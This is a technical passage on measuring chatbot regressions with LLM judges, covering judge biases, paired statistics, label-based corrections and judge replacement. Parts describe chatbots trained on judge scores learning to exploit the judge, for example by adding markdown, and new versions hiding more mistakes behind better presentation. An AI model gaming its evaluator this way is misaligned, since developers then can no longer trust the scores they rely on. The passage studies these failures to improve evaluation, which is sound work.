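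Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a different control for favouritism. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how often it still chose that answer. Then they replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, the cause was its failure to identify the better answer, not favouritism.

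Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty about the right answer accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On one set of general questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own inferior answer with a probability of 39%, only 7 points higher than for the replacement answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the probability was 44%, which was 23 points higher than for the replacement. The judges in these tests, as in Awuni and colleagues', were mostly several generations old.

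A third experiment, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used no prose. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, then rated their own and one another's choices without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own choices 1.09 points higher than the others' on a 7-point scale, but most of the other judges liked Kimi's choices too. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the harshness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

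This result doesn't contradict Awuni and colleagues', because the models here chose from prewritten sentences, so their own wording never appeared. If some self-preference is real, wording is a likely source, since a judge can more easily predict text from its own model family. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the judge assigned each token of same-family text about twice the probability it assigned a token from another family. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, though this association doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference.

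Fluency scores may be especially vulnerable to this, since readable prose also tends to be predictable. Consider two replies to the user planning dinner:

- "I'd do a mushroom lasagne. It keeps, so you can build it on Friday."
- "A mushroom lasagne is a great choice! It's hearty, comforting and perfect for making ahead."

People might well find two replies equally fluent, but if the judge's model family typically writes like the second, the judge may give it a 5 and the first a 4. If the old version of a chatbot writes like the first reply and the developer trains the new version on text from the judge's family, the chatbot's fluency score can rise although readers notice no improvement. That rise can hide a real fault, such as more frequent repetition.

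*Preference Leakage* (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on their own text. It trained models on text from each of three strong models, then used the same three as judges. When two versions of a chatbot share an underlying model and similar training data, most of a judge's preference for related models should cancel out in the comparison. The preference is a risk when the developer changes the underlying model or the source of the training text.

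The simplest correction is to use a judge from an unrelated model family, though families are not always easy to separate because a model from one company may have learned from another company's outputs. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write and score image captions. After adjusting for each judge's harshness and each writer's quality, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Some related models also favoured each other, which they think may come from shared components and training data.

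Combining several judges reduced the bias in that study without worsening agreement with people, but a panel has to be balanced. Awuni and colleagues found that the panel's composition changed 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that gave each family equal weight. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the members share, such as a liking for markdown.

### Tone and formatting

Markdown affected four of Soumik's five judges more than length did. They compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, in both orders, and mostly chose the markdown version. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. These two preferred markdown 57% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 53%, while the other four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. Two people and 30 pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between the people and those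 four judges is large.

Emotional tone had the largest effect on the newer judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote correct answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry answer to a sum about the price of two cars begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" A lower score for overall quality would be reasonable, since a user would not want to read that. The rewrites may also have made some answers less clear. But a rude sentence can be as fluent as a polite one, so a change in its fluency score because of its tone would be bias.

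The newer judges also penalized good answers that contained an invented citation. Lukassen and colleagues note that some of the citations were implausible, so the penalty may have been justified. The test does not show how the judges would treat real sources.

In Soumik's study, asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing the formatting from both replies before judging is more thorough, but the judge then can't detect when a new version presents a simple answer as a confusing list of fragments, so formatting still needs a separate check. Tone is harder to remove, because rewriting a reply in a neutral tone would also change the prose that the judge is supposed to rate.

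These biases cancel only if the two versions have a similar style, and developers often change style on purpose. If a new version adds headings to every answer or greets the user more warmly, part of the change in its fluency score may come from the new style.

### Labels that name the author

Chae and colleagues used the same story elements to measure the effect of labels alone. Each judge rated a set of elements once with the label "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The first label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale, no matter who had made the selection. Compared with the unlabelled test, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores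 for those labelled as another model's.

The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the test with research proposals. The overall rating rose by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale, but the feasibility rating fell slightly, so a label doesn't always make a judge more generous.

Chae and colleagues suggest that a judge's bias depends on whether it identifies a text as its own, either from the text itself or from a label. Famous names had little effect on the newer judges when Lukassen and colleagues attributed the worse answer to GPT-5.6 and the better one to the old Llama-2-7B.

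Label bias is easy to correct by leaving model names and labels such as "old version" or "candidate for release" out of the judge's prompt. The developer should also check the replies for names, because a chatbot may introduce itself. A label does no harm if both versions carry it, but marking only the new version as the judge's own work biases the comparison. Removing labels doesn't stop a judge from recognising a familiar style, and Chae and colleagues did not test whether that recognition has the same effect as a label.

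### Scores that bunch together

Unlike the other biases, bunching can distort a comparison even when it affects both versions of the chatbot equally. The judge gives the same score to two replies of different quality, which hides the difference between them.

Gondara and colleagues measured this for three judges that scored 15,406 answers. They calculated

effective levels = 1 / probability that two random answers get the same score

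On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges used at most 37 of the 101 possible scores, and between 75% and almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five. Two answers received the same score as often as they would if the judges had used only 7 to 10 scores equally often, compared with 3 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. With yes/no verdicts, answers to a question tied for best in 77% to 78% of cases.

A judge can often pick the better of two answers even when it has given them the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time gave 67% of pairs the same score. When it directly compared tied pairs in which one answer was known to be better, it chose a winner almost every time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

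Some judges give most answers scores near the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 models gave most solutions to mathematics problems nearly 10 out of 10, while OpenAI's open-weight judges used much more of the scale. A fluency judge that behaved like the Qwen models would hide small drops in fluency.

Other judges avoid the extremes of the scale. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of one set of essays 62 points above the human marks on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges' scores for language learners' essays rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points for each extra point in the human scores. Noise explains part of this, but the scores of a judge as noisy as one human rater would have risen by more than 0.50 points. The judges were least accurate on grammar. If a fluency judge compressed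 its scores as much, a drop of half a point in human ratings would appear as a drop of about 0.15 to 0.2 points.

The choice of scale can also move scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales and converted the results to a 0-to-100 range. The converted scores differed from those on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points in 14.2% of cases. On a set of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 with the 0-to-5 scale and 88.3 with an unusual scale from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer therefore can't reliably compare a new version's score with an old one from a different scale, even after converting it.

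Weighting each possible score by its token probability, as G-Eval does, breaks many of the ties. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), a study of how to combine judges, scores computed from token probabilities gave an average rank correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.26 for the printed scores and 0.37 for both together. But weighting can't restore a difference that the judge doesn't detect. Pairwise comparison also helps with ties, but it reintroduces position bias.

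### Training a chatbot to please its judge

All of these biases matter more when a developer uses the judge's scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot can then score higher without getting better, as the small dialogue model described earlier did. If the judge gives extra points for markdown, the chatbot will tend to produce more markdown, because that is often easier to learn than writing better.

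Reward models, which score replies during training, have the same weakness. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites a 2023 study in which reward models gave longer replies higher scores even when the extra text didn't help. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics. One older model chose the right solution 84% of the time when it was wordy, but 50% when it was concise. After a correction removed that difference, the model scored about 46% in both cases, which is no better than guessing, so length had been the only thing it was using. Another model had the opposite bias. It chose the right solution 56% of the time when it was wordy and 81% when it was concise, and the correction raised the first figure to 76% without lowering the second.

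A bias can affect training even if it never changes which reply wins. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant changes, such as adding a citation or changing the tone, often moved a decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict. A pairwise test would not detect those shifts, but training can use the probability itself as the reward, and each shift then pushes the chatbot slightly towards the irrelevant feature.

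A judge is a poor choice for a chatbot's final test if the developer trained the chatbot on that judge's scores or kept revising it to raise them.

If a chatbot has learned to exploit one judge, it is better to score it with a different one, but the second judge may misjudge many of the same replies. Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models and newer LLM judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. People should therefore also read a sample of replies from both versions of the chatbot without knowing which is which.

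## Deciding whether a new version is worse

Two equally good versions of a chatbot rarely get identical scores. The developer has to decide whether chance or the judge's errors could explain the difference. It is easier to consider chance first, assuming that every label is correct.

### Dialogues that change verdict

Suppose both versions reply to the same 400 test dialogues, and perfect labels say whether each reply is fluent:

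| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 350 | 26 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 10 |

The old version passes 376 dialogues (94%) and the new one 364 (91%). The 360 dialogues with the same verdict for both versions cancel out, so the whole difference comes from the 26 that got worse and the 14 that got better. With b for the first number, c for the second and N for all the dialogues:

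change = (c − b) / N = −12/400 = −3 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √(40 − 0.36) / 400 = 1.57 points

The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 6.1 points worse to 0.1 points better. It barely includes zero, so chance remains a possible explanation.

A developer who has only the two pass rates must treat them as separate samples:

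standard error = √(0.94 × 0.06/400 + 0.91 × 0.09/400) = 1.86 points

This unpaired interval is wider, from 6.6 points worse to 0.6 better, because it doesn't account for some dialogues being hard for both versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference on each question for this reason. Pairing often helps more than it does in this example. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, a paired comparison typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

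Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a test that looks only for declines. If the versions are equally good, each changed verdict is as likely to be an improvement as a decline, so the chance of 26 or more declines among 40 changes is 4.0%, which is below the usual 5% limit. The two-sided version, which also looks for improvements, gives 8.1%. Either test is legitimate, but the developer has to choose one before seeing the results.

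A large number of changed verdicts isn't by itself evidence of a regression. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same Llama model on about 25,000 questions, 1.3% of the verdicts changed, and running it on different software or hardware changed up to 2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy. Two compressed copies of the model changed 8.7% and 9.0% of the verdicts. The first was no less accurate than the original, while the second lost 0.8 points of accuracy because more of its changes were for the worse.

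For scores from 1 to 5, the developer can subtract the old score from the new one for each dialogue and average the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 400 dialogues give an interval of about 0.08 points on either side of the average. Kübler and colleagues advise against converting such scores to pass or fail before testing them, because doing so discards information.

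### How many dialogues a test needs

The number of dialogues depends on the smallest drop the developer wants to detect and on how often verdicts change:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the true drop and d is the share of dialogues whose verdict changes. The 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which statisticians call 80% power. If 10% of verdicts change, as in the example, the formula gives:

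| True drop | Dialogues needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 310 |
| 3 points | about 860 |
| 2 points | about 1,950 |
| 1 point | about 7,800 |

A suite of 400 dialogues would detect a 3-point drop slightly less than half the time. Small test sets can reliably detect only large differences, a problem that *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) described for language researchers years before LLM judges became common.

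Averaging several replies to each dialogue reduces noise, so the test can detect smaller differences. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the smallest detectable difference on a test of 164 questions was about 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Five replies to one dialogue still count as one observation, and if the developer counts them as five dialogues, the interval will be too narrow.

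Similar dialogues cause the same problem. Forty variants of a question about vegetarian dinners mostly test one thing. Kotawala compared nine pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard for a test of about 12,000 questions, and found that the score gaps in four pairs were too small for a test of that size to resolve. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised the number to six.

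Kotawala also warns that some common sample-size calculators return the number needed in each of two separate groups. A user who applies the standard reduction for pairing to that number gets about half the required sample size. In Kotawala's example, the result is 515 when the correct figure is 1,028.

Developers can save money by dropping dialogues whose verdict never changes. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness and found that 5,604 of 12,032 questions gave the same result every time. Dropping those questions cut the test by nearly half but kept most of the ones whose verdicts changed in compressed copies of the model. This is riskier for a chatbot, since a new fault may appear in a dialogue that every earlier version passed, so developers should still run the full suite before a major release.

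Testing several criteria raises the chance of a false alarm. With separate 5% tests of fluency, sensibleness and specificity, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% if the results are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by three. Detecting a 3-point drop then takes about 1,150 dialogues, up from 860. Holm's method is slightly more sensitive. It compares the smallest of the three p-values with 5%/3, the next with 5%/2 and the largest with 5%, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

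Kübler and colleagues propose other ways to combine results, such as pooling all the verdicts, which works best when every task declines together, or testing the single largest drop, which works best when only one task declines. Their methods assume that each task has its own questions. A developer who scores each reply on three criteria would have to adapt them, because three ratings of the same reply are not independent.

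An interval that includes zero does not show that the versions are equally good, since the one above also includes a 6-point drop. To conclude that nothing important has been lost, the developer has to set the largest tolerable drop in advance and check that the interval excludes drops that large or larger. If the new version is just as good and 10% of verdicts change, the developer needs about 1,960 dialogues for an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point drop.

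### How judge errors change the difference

So far every label has been correct. A judge passes some bad replies and fails some good ones, so its pass rate differs from the true one:

judged pass rate = F + J × true pass rate

F is the false-acceptance rate, and J is the true-acceptance rate minus F. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that passes good and bad replies at the same rate has a J of 0. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good replies and 30% of bad ones, so that J is 0.65. The old version's 94% becomes 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.94 = 91.1%, and the new version's 91% becomes 89.2%, so the 3-point drop shrinks to about 2 points.

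This shrinkage makes regressions harder to detect but doesn't change their direction. If 10% of the judge's verdicts change between versions, the developer needs about 2,050 dialogues to detect the smaller drop, compared with 860 if the labels were perfect.

Version-dependent judge error is more dangerous. In the last two rows of this table, the judge treats the new version's replies more leniently:

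| Judge's treatment of the new version | Old version | New version | Judged change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 94.0% | 91.0% | −3.0 |
| Same error rates as for the old version | 91.1% | 89.2% | −2.0 |
| Passes 55% of bad replies, not 30% | 91.1% | 91.4% | +0.3 |
| Passes 98% of good replies, not 95% | 91.1% | 91.9% | +0.8 |

In both cases the regression looks like a small improvement. In the last row, a slight change in the judge's behaviour is enough to cause this, because good replies outnumber bad ones by ten to one. When most replies are fluent, a judge that becomes a little more generous to good replies distorts the comparison more than one that starts to miss many bad ones. A new style that the judge slightly dislikes can also look like a regression.

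Scoring more dialogues narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct bias in the judge's scores. With 100,000 dialogues, a developer could become confident that the worse version is better.

Any of the biases described earlier can have this effect if the two versions differ in length, formatting or tone. Rescoring an anchor set cannot reveal the problem, because that frozen set of old outputs contains none of the new version's replies.

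### Version-dependent error in coding and customer service

The most detailed measurements come from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, September 2026), which studied software that acts on a user's behalf, not chatbot fluency. Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 version pairs from 35 public entries by mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model repair software. Most pairs were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Each version had tried to fix the same 250 reported problems, and automated tests had recorded whether each fix worked.

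GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol read the problem and the proposed fix and judged whether the fix would work. Claude Opus 5.5 was meant to be a fourth judge, but an outage left its results incomplete. The three judges each compared 20 pairs, for a total of 60 comparisons.

Li detected judge errors that depended on the version in 32 of the 60 comparisons. The same result appeared in about 1% of comparisons with simulated judges whose errors depended only on the problem and on whether the fix worked. The judges' estimates of the change between versions were wrong by 3.8 points on average and by 11.6 at worst. Half of the real changes were smaller than 5 points.

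Judges' scores can make a change look like an improvement when the share of problems solved shows no clear difference. After a change to the settings and software around Claude Sonnet 4.5, that share fell by 0.4 points, well within chance. The scores given by the judges GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points, and both intervals excluded zero.

The judges and the tests led to different conclusions in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight, a judge's scores indicated an improvement that the tests could not establish, and in three they missed an improvement that the tests did establish. No judge confidently rated a better version as worse. Simulated judges without version-dependent error disagreed with the tests more often, in about a third of comparisons, so version-dependent error did not make decisions worse overall.

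None of the 20 new versions in the study was significantly worse than its predecessor, so the study can't show how often the judges would have missed a real decline. The judges accepted failed fixes more readily when they came from stronger systems. After adjusting for differences in the problems, the rank correlation between a system's success rate and this leniency averaged 0.82. The correlation was 0.94 in a follow-up with eight versions of another coding system. If a new version simply became less capable, its failures might look less convincing, and the judge might even exaggerate the drop. The worry is that a new version makes more mistakes but presents them better, so the judge misses the decline.

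Li also compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are different systems rather than versions of one, as customer-service agents on a public test called τ-bench. On retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude when graded by the final state of the shop's database. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points above Claude, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1, so a developer who relied on it would have confidently chosen the worse system.

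Part of the explanation is that the agents' instructions forbid using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, 7.4 times on average in its successful retail ones, while GPT-4o averaged 0.5. The database check doesn't test for this, but the judge was told to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol mentioned the rule in nearly a third of its reasons for failing Claude's successful conversations, and in none of its reasons for failing GPT-4o's. It may have been right to object under the policy. The developer has to decide which standard to use before measuring the judge's errors.

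In customer service, requiring at least three of four judges to approve a conversation reduced the error on retail tasks to 0.5 points, because the judges' errors partly cancelled. In the coding study, however, a majority vote of three judges was wrong by 4.3 points on average, no better than a single judge.

The coding judges typically accepted between 40% and 66% of failed fixes, but they had to predict whether code would work without running it. We expect lower error rates for fluency because an awkward sentence is visible in the text. Judging sensibleness is more like judging code, since a contradiction can be hard to spot in a well-written reply. The automated tests also make mistakes, and no human reviewers had checked the disputed fixes when Li published.

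Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, found a similar problem with close comparisons. They had a judge score 25 configurations of customer-service agents. The judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the agents' actual success, and it clearly separated deliberately broken agents from working ones. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, the judge ranked the worse one higher in 31% of cases, compared with under 1% for wider gaps. The 31% figure is imprecise, with an interval from about 12% to 50%. The results still support using a judge to catch large regressions, but not to settle small differences.

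### Correcting the judge with human labels

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, the formula for the judged pass rate can be turned around:

estimated true rate = (judged pass rate − F) / J

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. People label a sample of replies, the developer estimates F and J from that sample, and the confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both. In the example with equal error rates, the estimator corrects the new version's 89.15% to its true value, (0.8915 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 91%.

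The method works even if the labelled sample contains an unusual share of bad replies, so a developer can add more of them, provided the judge accepts the added replies as often as it accepts the bad replies in the test. This helps when most replies are good. A random sample of 300 replies with a 94% pass rate contains only about 18 bad ones, which is too few to distinguish a false-acceptance rate of 30% from one of 10% or 50%.

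Reusing the old version's labels to correct the new version's score saves work, but it can make the comparison less accurate. Suppose the judge passes 30% of the old version's bad replies but 55% of the new version's. If the developer corrects the new version's score with the 30% rate, the score rises from 91.4% to 94.5%. The new version is actually 3 points worse than the old one, but it appeared 0.3 points better before the correction and appears 0.5 points better after it.

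The correction divides any version-dependent error by J, so the error grows as J falls. Li's coding judges typically had a J between 0.19 and 0.38 on the version pairs, which would turn a 5-point error into one of 13 to 26 points. When Li corrected each new version's scores using labels from its predecessor, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and 59 of the 60 comparisons got worse. Sampling noise accounts for some of this increase, but when simulated judges had no version-dependent error, the error rose to only about 1.7 times its uncorrected size.

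Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in tests of factual knowledge. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with one set of labels for both models widened the gap to 33.0 points. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. Checking that difference requires labels for both models, which removes much of the benefit of reusing old labels.

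Prediction-powered inference takes a more direct approach. The developer draws a random sample of the test dialogues, has people label both versions' replies, and measures how far the judge's estimate of the change is from theirs:

corrected change = judge's change on all dialogues − (judge's change on the sample − people's change on the sample)

Suppose the judge's verdicts show a gain of 0.3 points over 2,000 dialogues. On a random 300 of them, its verdicts show a gain of 0.7 points, while human labels show a loss of 2.7. The judge is 3.4 points too favourable to the new version, so the corrected change is 0.3 − 3.4 = −3.1 points. The correction works even if the judge's errors differ between versions, because the sample measures their combined effect on this comparison. This simple formula requires a random sample, so it doesn't hold if the developer labels only the dialogues where the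 judge's verdict changed.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with randomly chosen labels, this method gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight the less informative its verdicts are, and in the extreme uses the human labels alone. Fiedler found that PPI++ with separate labels for each model behaved best overall, but it doesn't make up for a very poor judge. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead but still estimated the lead at about 14 points.

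### How many labels a judge saves

Once people have labelled both versions, the judge adds little precision. With 80 labelled pairs, Li's average interval for the coding comparisons was 14.9 points wide without the judge and 14.2 with PPI++, or about 5% narrower. The unrefined method widened it to 19.8 points. On a separate set of web-browsing tasks, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13%.

Close versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so a judge has to be accurate on the few where they differ, because only those show the effect of the change. According to Li, using a judge multiplies the number of labelled pairs needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's score differences between versions and the true differences. The coding judges' typical ρ of 0.21 would reduce the number of labelled dialogues needed to detect the 3-point drop in the fluency example from 860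 to about 825. The web-browsing judges' typical ρ of 0.46 would reduce it to about 680. These figures assume that the judge has already scored a much larger set of dialogues.

Results on people's preferences are also modest. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), Lee and colleagues compared a corrected judge with the same number of human labels used alone. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, none of the seven judges tested gave a more precise result than the human labels alone. Even GPT-5.2 agreed with only 68% of human votes. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help. A good fluency judge might do better than the coding judges, but the developer would need to measure ρ to know.

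### An apparent regression in GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a safety test that combines harmful requests with known tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Automatic graders then check whether the replies break OpenAI's rules. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the graders. The rest appeared to be a real regression in some cases in the "illicit" category, which OpenAI planned to investigate further.

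On another test, which combined text and images about self-harm, OpenAI examined the failures by hand and found that the grader had wrongly marked some replies as unsafe. It concluded that the model met its safety requirements for launch.

Both cases show why people should read the failures before accepting an apparent regression. The first score overstated the decline, but OpenAI would have missed a real decline if it had blamed the grader for every failure. The card gives no count of either kind of error, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop was real.

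Reading only the failures can uncover good replies that the judge failed, but never bad replies that it passed, so every correction raises the new version's score. If nobody checks the old version in the same way, the comparison is biased towards the new one. The card doesn't describe a matching check of GPT-5.1's results or of replies that passed. Checking a random sample of both versions' replies, including those that passed, avoids this bias.

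### A release rule

Li recommends labelling fresh outputs from both versions before every release. Bodhwani and colleagues would check the judge less often, whenever the configuration changes, and trust it in between for differences it has been able to detect. For a chatbot that changes weekly, a reasonable compromise is to let the judge alone screen small changes for large drops, and to use the full procedure when the model, its training data or its writing style changes:

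1. Before the test, set the largest acceptable drop for each criterion and calculate how many dialogues are needed to rule it out. If people can label only 300 dialogues, a limit of 1 or 2 points is unrealistic.
2. Run both versions on the same dialogues, and have the same judge score all the replies during the same period, without version names.
3. Calculate the paired change and its interval for each criterion, allowing for the number of criteria. If the judge reports a clear drop, hold the release and read the replies. If it doesn't, continue to the next step.
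4. Choose dialogues at random and have people label both versions' replies, without showing them the judge's verdicts or which version wrote which reply. Li suggests 40 dialogues as a rough minimum for a trustworthy interval, but a useful one usually takes hundreds.
5. Estimate the change with PPI++, or from the human labels alone if the judge adds nothing. Report the judge's true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates separately for each version.
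6. Release the new version if the whole interval lies above the acceptable drop, and reject it if the whole interval lies below. If the interval includes the limit, label more dialogues, or record that the test could not rule out an unacceptable drop and who decided to release anyway.

In the opening example, the interval runs from 6.1 points worse to 0.1 points better. With a limit of 3 points, the new version could be worse by more than that, so the developer would have to label more dialogues or take responsibility for the risk, even though the difference would not be significant in a test for any change at all.

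## What happens when the judge itself is replaced

A record of a chatbot's quality over several years is consistent only if the same judge produced all of it. A developer can't guarantee that with a judge model that runs on its provider's servers, because the provider decides how long the model stays available.

OpenAI has already retired GPT-4. According to its *Deprecations* page, it shut down three GPT-4 snapshots (fixed, dated copies of a model) on 26 March 2026. It scheduled gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-turbo for removal on 23 October from its API, the service through which programs call its models, and by November it no longer listed them among upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI plans to shut down the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It announced that date three months ahead, although it promises on the same page to give at least six months' notice for generally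 available models.

More recent judges don't last much longer. OpenAI is due to retire GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after their release. GPT-5 nano judged the counselling dialogues described earlier and GPT-5 mini judged the coding fixes, so after that date other researchers won't be able to repeat those tests with the same judges.

Other providers offer little help in keeping an old judge available. Microsoft retired gpt-4-0613 on its Azure cloud on 6 June 2025, over a year before OpenAI did, and scheduled GPT-4 Turbo's retirement for 11 November 2025. GPT-4.1 is an exception, as Microsoft lists it on its cloud for US government customers until 14 October 2027. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they have to ask its sales team.

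Once access to a judge model ends, nobody can use it to score new versions of a chatbot. If GPT-4o gave December's version an average fluency score of 4.6 before access ended, the developer can't find out what it would have given February's.

### Changes under the same name

A hosted judge can also change while it is still available. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, when the provider keeps the model but changes its delivery, such as the safety filters or default settings, from product drift, when the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. Choosing a dated snapshot guards against silent replacement but not against changes in delivery.

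*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a Claude model's yes-no bias halved between two rounds of tests, while a related component stayed the same. Anthropic says in its documentation that it doesn't update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior" and recommends recording the date of every test.

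*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the evaluator. The measured effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced model update, but a fault in the experiment's software could also have produced eight exact zeros.

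### Three ways a new judge can differ

Suppose an old judge scored five dialogues for fluency, with each score averaged over several calls. The other columns show three possible replacements.

| Dialogue | Old judge | Shifted scale | Changed order | Collapsed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
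| E | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The judge with the shifted scale scores every dialogue half a point higher than the old judge. The developer can correct this completely by recalibrating, which means converting one judge's scores to the other's scale. This can be done by subtracting 0.5 from each new score or by raising a pass mark of 3.5 to 4.0.

The judge with the changed order has the same average score as the old one, but the rank correlation between their scores is only 0.3. No conversion that keeps higher scores above lower ones can put A back below B. A developer could write a lookup table that turns A's 3.0 into 2.0 and B's 2.0 into 2.5, but it would be reliable only for these five dialogues, because another dialogue that gets a 3.0 from the new judge might have got a 4.0 from the old one.

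When the scores collapse, every dialogue gets a 3.0, and the scores no longer show which dialogue is better. No formula can recover that ranking from the scores, because any formula gives equal results for equal scores.

A developer who checked only the average would worry about the one judge that is easy to repair and miss the other two.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe all three changes with one formula:

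score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the judge's assessment of one aspect of the text, each w is the weight of that aspect, b is the judge's general leniency, and g converts the total to a score. If only b changes, the scale shifts. If g becomes nearly flat, the scores bunch together. If the weights change relative to one another, some pairs of texts swap places in the ranking.

Suppose an old fluency judge gives grammar a weight of 0.7 and ease of reading 0.3, and its replacement reverses those weights. One reply scores 5 for grammar and 2 for ease of reading, and another scores 3 and 4. The old judge rates the first reply higher, by 4.1 to 3.3. The new judge rates the second higher, by 3.7 to 2.9. The ranking changes because the two judges define fluency differently, and neither has made a mistake.

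### Replacing three open-weight judges

Zhang and Yang tested three judge replacements using open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Every judge scored the same 348 machine-learning research proposals, not dialogues. Of these proposals, 48 served as anchors: 12 sound ones, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones. Shifts and gaps are in standard deviations.

| Replacement | Average shift outside the anchors | Gap between sound and flawed anchors | Change in the top 30% |
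|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% |

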